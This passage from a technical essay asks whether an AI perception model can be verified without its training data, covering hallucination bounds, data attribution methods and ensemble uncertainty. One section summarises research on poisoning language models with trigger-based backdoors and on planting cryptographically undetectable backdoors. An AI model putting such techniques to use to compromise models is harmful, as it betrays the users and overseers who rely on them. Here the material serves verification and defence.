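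*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a bound on the error of this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n observations is within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the true missing mass. In the example, the true value is between about 0.14 and 0.26 with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate also depends on how the observations are sorted into kinds, because finer kinds produce more singletons.

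Natural collections contain many rare things. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's training text and found that a few, such as France, are very frequent and most are much rarer. The research suite *LMEnt* (2025) uses a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens in which 115 million hyperlinks point to entities. Of the entities with any link, 993,000, or nearly a quarter, have exactly one. But the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a new link would point to an unseen entity is only 993,000 / 115,000,000, or about 0.9 per cent. This estimate is rough because links are not independent draws.

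### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and Vempala use the missing mass to show how often a language model must hallucinate, or generate plausible falsehoods. Their theorem applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match frequencies. For example, the statements that such a model gives a probability of one in a million make up, on average, a millionth of real text each.

Suppose the missing mass is 20 per cent. A calibrated model then has to give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. Some facts are arbitrary, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and nothing in the training data helps to separate the true unseen statements from the false ones. The false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to them. In the simplest version, the bound holds with probability at least 99 per cent over training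 sets:

hallucination rate ≥ s − c − 300 · F/H − 7/√n.

Here s is the share of singletons, c is the model's miscalibration, F and H are the numbers of true and false statements of the relevant type, and n is the number of training documents. With s = 0.2, perfect calibration, a million false statements for every true one, and 100 million documents, the bound is 0.199.

The theorem applies to any learning algorithm, but it makes these assumptions:

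- The documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each contains at most one fact of this type.
- The training data contain no falsehoods.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.
- Given the training data, no unseen statement is much more likely than the others.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

The second assumption is harmless, since errors in the training data would presumably make hallucination worse. The fourth is essential, because if a pattern makes some unseen statements more likely than others, a model can learn the pattern and hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under a weaker version of this assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training collection is large enough.

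Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". They assume that each question has one correct answer, with only one way to write it, and that the answers are random and independent of one another. They also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. With probability at least 99 per cent,

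error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − c,

where s is now the share of training examples whose question occurs only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and c measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Birthdays have 364 wrong answers. If s is 0.2, a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples gets at least 18 per cent of such questions wrong. For 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is empty.

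*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a test on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It rose more slowly than the singleton share because miscalibration also increased. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the examples increased miscalibration further and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

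A model can therefore fall below the bound if it is not calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues note that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates if it answers only a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The bound does not constrain the robot's perception. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, so E is 1 and the formula subtracts 2. Whether an image shows a person is also not an arbitrary fact, because people share features that a network can learn. Kalai and Vempala call facts that follow from rules systematic, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. For example, a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written it down.

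### Covered inputs with wrong answers

The web contains falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models repeat errors from their training data. Later tuning removes some of these, such as common misconceptions. Photographs can mislead a network without containing anything false. If most pictures of hand-cranked devices come from sellers and show them empty, the network may learn to associate the shape with an empty vehicle. The training data would cover the person in fog, but these pictures would make the network less likely to detect the person. Udandarao and colleagues also found that many captions omit things the picture shows or mention things it doesn't.

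An attacker can also add misleading examples to the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to implant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the attacker needed a far smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest.

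If the same is true of image-text models, a larger collection makes the poisoned examples harder to find without making them less effective. Suppose 500 of the five billion photographs were poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them. The poisoned examples that make the network fail on images with the trigger would also make those images count as covered.

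Even clean training data would not be enough to make a component reliable if its developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any model that no efficient test can find by querying the model. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Roughly, the altered model changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature and otherwise behaves as before. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to notice a difference.

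A second theorem is more worrying for anyone who relies on a known training set. For some learning methods that use random features, a developer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the model's weights and all its training data. The developer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor would have to control those too. The scheme by Choi and colleagues makes the developer commit to its random seed in advance, but that may not be enough if the developer can choose the seed.

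The theorem does not cover every network or imply that such backdoors are common. Detection may also not be the only defence, since *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work on removing a backdoor without detecting it. But a verifier cannot infer from a clean list of photographs that the network behaves well on similar images.

### Uncovered inputs with right answers

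Models also answer many questions that their training data do not contain. Ye and colleagues tested this with school-level arithmetic word problems. Some were in OLMo 2's training data, while others had the same structure but different names and numbers. They compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. One was tuned to imitate good answers, and the other was also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives the percentage of problems that each version solved at the first attempt.

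| Problems | In the training data | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training part | Yes | 79.9 | 90.1 |
| MetaMath selection | Yes | 63.9 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K, test part | No | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| GSM1K | No | 69.7 | 82.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic | No | 67.1 | 83.4 |

Both versions of the model did better on all three unseen sets than on the MetaMath problems they had trained on. Ye and colleagues conclude that for reasoning, a problem's difficulty matters more than whether the model has seen it. Rejecting every unseen problem would have discarded mostly correct answers.

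However, the models combined familiar parts less reliably than a person who understood the method would. On GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers, the imitation-only version scored 8 points lower than on the GSM8K test problems, and the version with reinforcement learning scored 4 points lower. Given eight attempts, the version with reinforcement learning solved at least 95 per cent of each unseen set, so it could evidently solve most of the problems it got wrong at first. But the robot needs a dependable answer twice a second, with nobody available to pick the best of eight attempts.

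It is also debatable whether these problems were outside the training data's coverage. They closely resemble problems in the training data, so they would count as covered under a generous measure of relevance. A more generous measure makes it easier to maintain that models fail on uncovered inputs, but it also makes "covered" less informative about any particular input.

Arbitrary facts, by contrast, do have to be in the training data, because a model cannot derive them. On questions about events after OLMo 2's release, the models chose the right one of four options only 33 to 44 per cent of the time without worked examples in the prompt. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly in an open-ended version, to exclude facts that might have been in the training data. Without this filter, a gap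 between seen and unseen facts remained, although its size varied.

Detecting the person in fog seems more like doing arithmetic than recalling a birthday, since the image combines a human body, wheels and poor visibility, and the network has probably seen many examples of each. But success with word problems is weak evidence about photographs. A direct test would be to train the model twice, as Kandpal and colleagues did, the second time removing all pictures of hand-cranked devices in fog but keeping pictures of the devices in sunshine and of pedestrians in fog. If the second model still detected the person, the missing combination would not matter much. Only a developer could afford this test, and the result would apply only to that combination.

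### What the full list would be worth to the verifier

The verifier needs an error rate, which must be about 0.00000017 per decision for a 99 per cent guarantee over a shift. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the largest model was wrong about the most frequent entities 8 per cent of the time, nearly half a million times as often. A good network surely detects an ordinary pedestrian far more reliably than that, but the builder would still have to measure how reliably. The builder can't get this rate from the trend that Udandarao and colleagues found, because a straight line would pass 100 per cent at some finite count, so the trend has to bend before then. These studies don't estimate error rates as low as the robot requires.

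A full list of the training data would help the builder plan tests. If it contained 40,000 photographs of wheelchairs in fog and three of hand-cranked devices, the builder would test the model on the devices first and keep the robot out of fog until the results were good. The builder could test each group of inputs separately and weight the results by how common the group is on the robot's streets. The resulting estimate of the error rate would be valid even if the training data counts were misleading, because they only determine which groups the builder tests most.

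To estimate which things are rare in the training data, the builder may not need the developer's own list of that data. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five text collections. The order was nearly the same in all five, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means identical. Udandarao and colleagues also found strong correlations between image collections. A public collection should therefore show roughly which things are rare in a secret one, unless the developer's filters have changed the mixture.

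## Data attribution as a substitute for a known training set

Counting relevant photographs requires somebody to decide which ones are relevant. Data attribution avoids that choice by estimating how a model's output would change if somebody removed or reweighted particular training examples. Suppose that without 200 photographs by sellers of empty hand-cranked devices, the robot's model would have given the person in fog a probability of 5 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. Those photographs affected the output, even though nobody would have listed them as examples of people in fog.

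The ideal measurement is leave-one-out retraining, in which the developer trains the model once with example m and once without it:

effect of removing m = f(z_q, θ₋ₘ) − f(z_q, θ).

The query z_q is the input under study, here the foggy image, and f is the quantity of interest, here the probability of a person. θ is the weights after training on all N examples, and θ₋ₘ is the weights after training without example m. Five billion photographs would require five billion extra training runs, each leaving out one photograph, and then more, because runs on the same data differ by chance and the results have to be averaged over several.

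In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish this counterfactual from giving an example slightly more weight and from replacing the whole data mixture. They warn that an estimate for one of these changes does not carry over to the others.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive it in a form equivalent to

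f(z_q, θ₋ₘ) − f(z_q, θ) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(z_q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).

- L(z_m, θ) is the model's loss on example m, and ∇L(z_m, θ) is its gradient, a list that shows how the loss changes with each weight.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ∇f(z_q, θ) shows how the output for the query changes with each weight. The raised T turns this list into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

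When training reaches the lowest possible average loss, the gradient of that loss is zero. Without example m, the gradient would no longer be zero, and the weights would have to move to a new minimum. They move a short way if the loss curves sharply and a long way if it is nearly flat, which is why the formula divides by the curvature, H. The weights shift by (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ), and multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the change in the output.

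Bae and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes that training reaches a unique best set of weights, which is unrealistic for neural networks. The formula also can't separate stages of training, which matters because later tuning may have moved a foundation model away from the best weights for its pretraining data.

The Hessian is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so people approximate it. EK-FAC treats layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues published in 2023, treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the end of training. It describes each example by its gradient, compresses the gradients by random projection, applies the simple formula for linear models, and averages over several trained models.

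Two projects applied such methods to large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. TrackStar (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) also compresses the gradients, which made it possible to search 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for the examples that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters.

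### Three points and a line

For a line through the origin, y = ax, we can calculate all of this exactly. Take three training examples with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃. Since 1² + 2² + 3² = 14, least squares gives a = (y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃) / 14, and the prediction at a new input x is

ax = (x/14) · y₁ + (2x/14) · y₂ + (3x/14) · y₃.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs, and the weight on example i is wᵢ = x·xᵢ/14. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives

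w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = x²(1 + 4 + 9) / 14² = x²/14.

Statisticians call this number the leverage of x. If each training output contains an independent random error with variance σ², the variance of the prediction is σ² times the leverage, or σ² · x²/14.

| | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the three outputs | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.71, 1.43, 2.14 |
| Leverage | 0.29 | 7.1 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction, if σ = 1 | 0.53 | 2.67 |
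| Effect of removing the third example, outputs 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing the third example, outputs 1, 2, 4 | −0.43 | −2.14 |

Here the weights show how much the prediction depends on each output (attribution). The sum of their squares, called the leverage, reflects coverage because it is small among the training inputs, where it is at most 9/14 or 0.64, and large far beyond them. The leverage also determines how uncertain the prediction is. With a thousand copies of each input, the leverage at x = 2 would fall to 0.00029, because the prediction would depend little on any single output.

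The agreement depends on the straight line being the right shape. The leverage is zero at x = 0, although no training input is there, because every line of this kind passes through the origin regardless of the data.

Influence scores, by contrast, can all be zero even when the prediction depends on the training data. With half the squared error as the loss, the influence function estimates that removing example i changes the prediction by −wᵢ · eᵢ, where the residual eᵢ is the training output minus the line's value at that input. If the outputs are 1, 2 and 3, the line fits perfectly, so every residual is zero and so is every influence score at every x. Removing any one example does leave the line unchanged. But if the third output had been 4, the prediction at x = 10 would have been 12.14 instead of 10.

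With outputs 1, 2 and 4, the third residual is 0.36. The influence function predicts that removing the third example lowers the prediction at x = 10 by 0.77, but refitting the line without it lowers the prediction by 2.14. The formula is only accurate for small changes, and the third example accounts for most of the leverage in this dataset. Removing one photograph from five billion is normally a small change, but removing a large group may not be.

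In the last row of the table, removing the third example has five times as much effect at x = 10 as at x = 2. If the robot's builder took strong influence as a sign of good coverage, they would trust the prediction where it is least trustworthy. Weak influence is no better as a sign of poor coverage, since it may only mean that the model fits the relevant photographs well or has seen thousands like them.

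### Following the whole training run

Unrolling multiplies the loss on training example m by 1 + ε in every batch that contains it, then applies the chain rule through each batch's weight update to calculate how the final weights change with ε. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling doesn't require training to have converged, and it can also handle several stages of training. However, the calculation needs the weights from every step.

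Bae and colleagues reduce this burden with SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. Because of this, six saved checkpoints were enough for their experiments.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It starts from the query's output and works backwards through training, loading the stored state and batch for each step and adding up each example's contributions. It also fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The result therefore describes what this particular model would have done with different data, rather than what many models trained the same way would have done on average, and this particular model is the one the robot's builder wants to know about.

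MAGIC only works if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Developers may have to modify their training procedure to make it smooth. Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and for the robot, each camera image is a separate query.

### Agreement with actual retraining

The usual way to score an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score:

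1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance leaving out 1 per cent each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Predict these outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples involved.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, where 0 means no relation.

When Ilyas and Engstrom left out 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, where existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. The score doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size, and those of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude. A verifier needs accurate sizes, though someone who only wants a list of suspicious examples may not.

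*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) provides open software for several of these methods and compares them on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using 400 retrained copies. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. TrackStar scored lowest of the four, but it is the method the paper recommends for the largest training sets.

Part of the error comes from a mistaken assumption about training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that many unrolling methods assume the simplest update rule, whereas developers nearly always use a more elaborate one called AdamW. At the lowest learning rate (the size of each update) they tried, using a formula derived for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.480 to 0.842 on GPT-2 and from 0.330 to 0.665 on a Llama model with a billion parameters. At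 the highest rate, the corrected method reached only 0.276 on Llama. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, tested the methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They removed one training sequence at a time, repeated the training, and calculated the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the resulting changes in loss:

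| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 | too large | too large |
| AdamW-influence, sample of weights | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | too large | too large |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | too large |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

"Too large" means that the method exceeded the memory or disk space of the test machine. AdamW-influence is the corrected method by Deng and colleagues. EK-FAC and TrackStar score much higher on GPT-2 than they did for Quirke and colleagues, which shows how much the result depends on the test. Liu and colleagues also examined further training rather than pretraining itself. They trained finished models on 512 short sequences, about 65,000 tokens, in 16 updates.

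An experiment by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, suggests that MAGIC's scores are unreliable over a full training run. They trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and applied MAGIC to them. In the model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step as it passed backwards through the run. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 per cent compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative removed the overflow, but the scores then agreed with retraining hardly better than chance (0.22 and 0.17 in two runs). Over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99.

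So the best method is nearly perfect over short stretches of training but close to useless over a complete training run, even for a model far smaller than the robot's. Somebody may find a way to stabilise it. But scoring a method takes hundreds of retraining runs, which nobody could afford for the largest models, so a developer would have to trust the estimates based on much smaller tests.

### Text matches and other kinds of similarity

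OLMoTrace, a tool for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, searches the whole training set for word-for-word matches with parts of a model's answer and shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens within seconds because it calculates no gradients.

Matlin and colleagues call this kind of search corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which estimates what shaped the model's behaviour. A document can support an output without having influenced the model, and the reverse is also possible. If a sentence occurs in 10,000 documents, OLMoTrace can show one of them even though deleting that document would not change the model's behaviour. TrackStar finds influential documents that never state the fact in question and only make the answer more plausible, for example by showing what kind of thing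 usually follows. The robot's model outputs a probability, so an exact text search has no text to match.

Other substitutes for gradients need less computation and compare examples by the model's internal states or by embeddings from another model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds (gradients, internal states, embeddings and word overlap) on 35 tuned language models. Methods of different kinds ranked the training documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

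They also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method. In their examples, word-overlap methods often picked up repeated phrases in the instructions instead of anything related to the task.

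Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the highly ranked documents, so their study does not show which method is right. But the robot's builder could get quite different lists of "relevant" photographs by choosing a different method.

### The training set as an input

A more basic problem is that all causal attribution methods take the training set as input. The influence function uses the gradient of a training example and a Hessian averaged over all training examples. SOURCE also needs checkpoints, and MAGIC needs the complete record of the training run. With only the weights, the robot's builder can calculate ∇f for the foggy image but has no training gradients to multiply it by. Attribution can therefore explain how a known training set shaped an output, but it can't replace an unknown one. Membership inference doesn't need the training set, but it only tests candidate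 examples that the builder already has.

The objection does not apply to data that the builder supplies. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE when they tune an open model themselves, because they produce the checkpoints. If the builder tuned the vision-language model on 10,000 of its own photographs, it could find out which of them raised or lowered the probability for the foggy image, but it would learn nothing more about the pretraining data.

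### If the developer runs the attribution

The developer has the data and could answer outsiders' queries. The builder would send the foggy image and receive the most influential photographs or, if these are confidential, a description of them. If they were mostly sellers' pictures of empty devices, the builder would have a likely explanation for the failure and would know what kind of photograph to add.

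The methods that need less computation make this feasible. On four H200 graphics processors, Liu and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 5.6 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, for a model with 110 billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take about eleven years on one four-processor machine, or four days on a thousand of them. The software can also store compressed gradients during training, which the developer could reuse for later queries.

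Attribution scores might still mislead. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and co-workers, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Scoring single tokens, with a correction for words that are common everywhere, gave four- to tenfold reductions. The document scores had also seemed to explain the toxicity, and only retraining showed that they were a poor guide.

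Attribution would be of limited use to a verifier even if the developer were honest and the method exact. The builder would still need something like the proof of training data by Choi and colleagues to know that the developer had searched all the training data. More importantly, attribution scores contain no information about the correct answer, so a list of influential photographs does not bound how often the robot fails to brake.

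### If a public collection stands in

If the model's weights are available, the builder could instead calculate influence scores for a public collection of photographs. This might work because things that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in others.

The influence function is less justified mathematically when applied to substitute data. It assumes that the weights minimise the loss on the data in question, but nobody trained the model on the substitute. The builder can estimate roughly how the output would change if a public photograph were now added to the training data, but this does not show whether the developer already used one like it.

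Lee and colleagues found that even having the right data may not be enough if the training run differs. They scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole families of data did carry over, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts strongly overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in each run. After all worked examples were deleted from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

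If images behave similarly, a public collection might show that pictures of wheelchairs matter for the robot's question and pictures of bicycles do not, but it would not identify which individual pictures matter. This would help the builder decide what to test. However, the verifier would also have to assume that the public collection resembles the secret one in the relevant respects, which can't be checked without the secret one.

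### If the developer publishes a summary

The line suggests a more promising arrangement. To calculate the leverage of any input, an outsider needs only the number 14 and not the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The equivalent for a linear model with many inputs is a matrix M, which the developer obtains by multiplying each training example's list of inputs by itself and adding up the results. The leverage is then

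h(x) = xᵀ M⁻¹ x.

If x is an embedding of 1,000 numbers, M has a million entries regardless of how many photographs went into it. Up to a constant, the corresponding expression for a whole network is ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f, which serves as a variance in the Laplace approximation. The developer could publish the EK-FAC approximation of H. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each of the two EK-FAC matrices has 16.8 million entries, as many as the layer has weights. The file would be a few times the size of the model, which is manageable for a company that already publishes the weights.

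A developer could go further and publish the stored gradients. The software by Liu and colleagues labels each gradient with a hash of its training example, so outsiders could calculate influence scores without seeing the photographs. However, anyone with an exact copy of an input could look up its hash and prove that the developer had used it. Companies that fear copyright lawsuits are therefore unlikely to publish the gradients with these hashes.

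The matrix discloses much less, but for the same reason it also reveals less about coverage. Fourteen examples with the input 1 produce the same 14 as the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The leverage at x = 3 is therefore 0.64 in both cases, although only one dataset contains that input. If the true relationship is a straight line, the difference doesn't matter. If it bends between 1 and 3, only the dataset with inputs 1, 2 and 3 could have shown it, and the published number doesn't indicate which dataset was used. An auditor would also have to confirm that the developer calculated the matrix from the real training data.

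Still, only this one of the three arrangements gives the verifier something it can use directly. The builder can choose a threshold c and define D as the set of all images with h(x) ≤ c. The robot can then check whether an image is in D with about a million multiplications if it uses embeddings. Unlike a region of high density, D does not change when the coordinates are rescaled or mixed linearly.

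The image of the person in fog may well be in D, because its embedding, and therefore its leverage, may be nearly the same as an empty street's. To measure how often the robot fails to brake for images in D, the builder needs photographs labeled with the correct answers, and the published matrix contains none.

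## Uncertainty estimates as a substitute for a known training set

Leverage is an uncertainty score, a number u(x) that should be high when a model's answer to the input x is unreliable. If such a score worked well enough, the robot's builder would not need to know which photographs the developer had trained the model on. The robot would brake whenever the probability of a person exceeded 1 per cent or the score exceeded a threshold c.

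As with leverage, the set D of all images with u(x) ≤ c is precisely defined, and it is easy to check whether an image belongs to it. But the network also has to make almost no errors on the images in D, and whether it does depends on what the score u(x) measures.

An uncertainty estimate that substitutes for a known training set should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. For example, uncertainty about whether a low shape in the fog is a person is epistemic, because there is already a right answer and a better network might find it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Uncertainty about whether a person waiting at the kerb will step out in the next second is largely of this type.

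### Disagreement between models

The usual epistemic score comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task with, for example, different random starting weights. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, because there each member's answer depends partly on chance.

Entropy measures how uncertain a single probability is. For a yes-or-no question it is

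H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is 0 bits when q is 0 or 1, and 1 bit when q is 0.5. If K members output the probabilities q₁ to q_K, with average q̄, their disagreement is

H(q̄) − [H(q₁) + … + H(q_K)] / K.

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the members' predictions removes the uncertainty within each member, which people usually take to be aleatoric.

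Suppose one member gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.53 bits. If both members gave 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

| Probabilities from two members | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
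|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.012 and 0.004 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.0015 |
| 0.004 and 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0 |

In the third row, one member's probability is above the robot's threshold of 1 per cent, while the other member's probability and the average are below it. The two probabilities lead to different braking decisions, but the members' disagreement in bits is about 350 times smaller than in the first row, because all these entropies are small when the probabilities are near zero. The builder can avoid this problem by making the robot brake whenever any member's probability exceeds 1 per cent. That rule doesn't help in the last row, where both members give the foggy image a probability of 0.4 per cent.

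### Errors that all members share

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², but every member has the form y = ax and is fitted by least squares to measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3. The slope is then (1 + 8 + 27) / 14, or about 2.57, so the prediction at x = 10 is 25.7, but the true value is 100. If each member learns from its own million slightly noisy measurements at these three points, all of them arrive at nearly the same slope and therefore nearly the same prediction at x = 10. More measurements at these points would bring the predictions even closer together without reducing the error.

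Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the avoidable part of a language model's loss in this way:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

L̄ is the average loss of the ensemble's members, L_pool is the loss of their pooled prediction, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. L̄ − L_pool is the error that pooling removes, and an ensemble can detect it. L_pool − E is the error that remains, including every error the members share.

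For the same reason, they object to treating the average entropy as purely aleatoric. All members might give the shape in the fog a probability of 0.5 because none of them has learned what such a device looks like. The formula would then subtract this lack of knowledge along with the randomness.

Their measurements on open language models are somewhat encouraging. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 31 per cent and avoidable error by about 42 per cent, so ensembles of larger models detect a larger share of that error. The 42 per cent figure is less certain because it depends on E, which is unknown for real text and which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, as it should be.

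However, they also trained small models themselves and found that adding training data beyond a moderate amount hardly changed the disagreement. Low disagreement therefore does not measure how much relevant data a model was trained on.

These were mostly ensembles of models with separate training runs. The robot's builder can't afford to pretrain several vision-language models, so the obvious alternative is to fine-tune several copies of one. Suppose the copies keep the pretrained layers, which turn an image x into an embedding φ(x), and copy k adds its own small classifier hₖ, so that its answer is hₖ(φ(x)). If the embedding of the person in fog is nearly the same as that of an empty street, every copy gives the two images nearly the same answer. Each copy has correctly learned that the empty street contains nobody, so they all give 0.4 per cent for the image of the person as well.

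Fine-tuning all the weights would weaken this argument, since the embeddings could then change differently in each copy. But the copies would still share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of shared training by branching ensemble members from one partly trained model, and found that the later the members branched, the less they disagreed. They expect the same limitation in ensembles that use LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them.

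Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, consider ensembles of independently trained foundation models impractical. Their substitute adds less than 1 per cent to the number of parameters, and they report that it performs about as well as an explicit ensemble. But they describe its members as different combinations of "the same underlying knowledge". If the pretrained model never learned to tell the device from fog, none of the members can supply that knowledge.

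Models from different developers might do better. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), different language models usually made different programming mistakes. The robot could query two companies' models and brake if either gave a probability above 1 per cent. If each model misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But if one model also misses a tenth of the people the other misses, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases.

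The builder can't learn this overlap from how often the models agree, because they also agree when both are right. The overlap may well be large, because things that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in others. One company may also have distilled its model from the other's, or both may have used the same teacher model. Someone who doesn't know how the companies trained their models can't rule out either.

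### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation derives an uncertainty score from a single trained model. It replaces the one set of trained weights with a bell-shaped distribution centred on them. The distribution is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is nearly flat. The variance of an output f is then approximately the expression that extends leverage to a whole network,

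∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

with the curvature H summed over all the training data.

With a pretrained model, H should include the pretraining data, which the builder doesn't have. Suppose the developer pretrained the line on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, which contribute a curvature of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The builder then fine-tunes it on two examples at x = 1, which add 2. With a noise variance of 1, the variance of the prediction at x = 3 is 9 divided by the total curvature:

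| Curvature used | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data only: 2 | 4.5 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning data: 16 | 0.56 |
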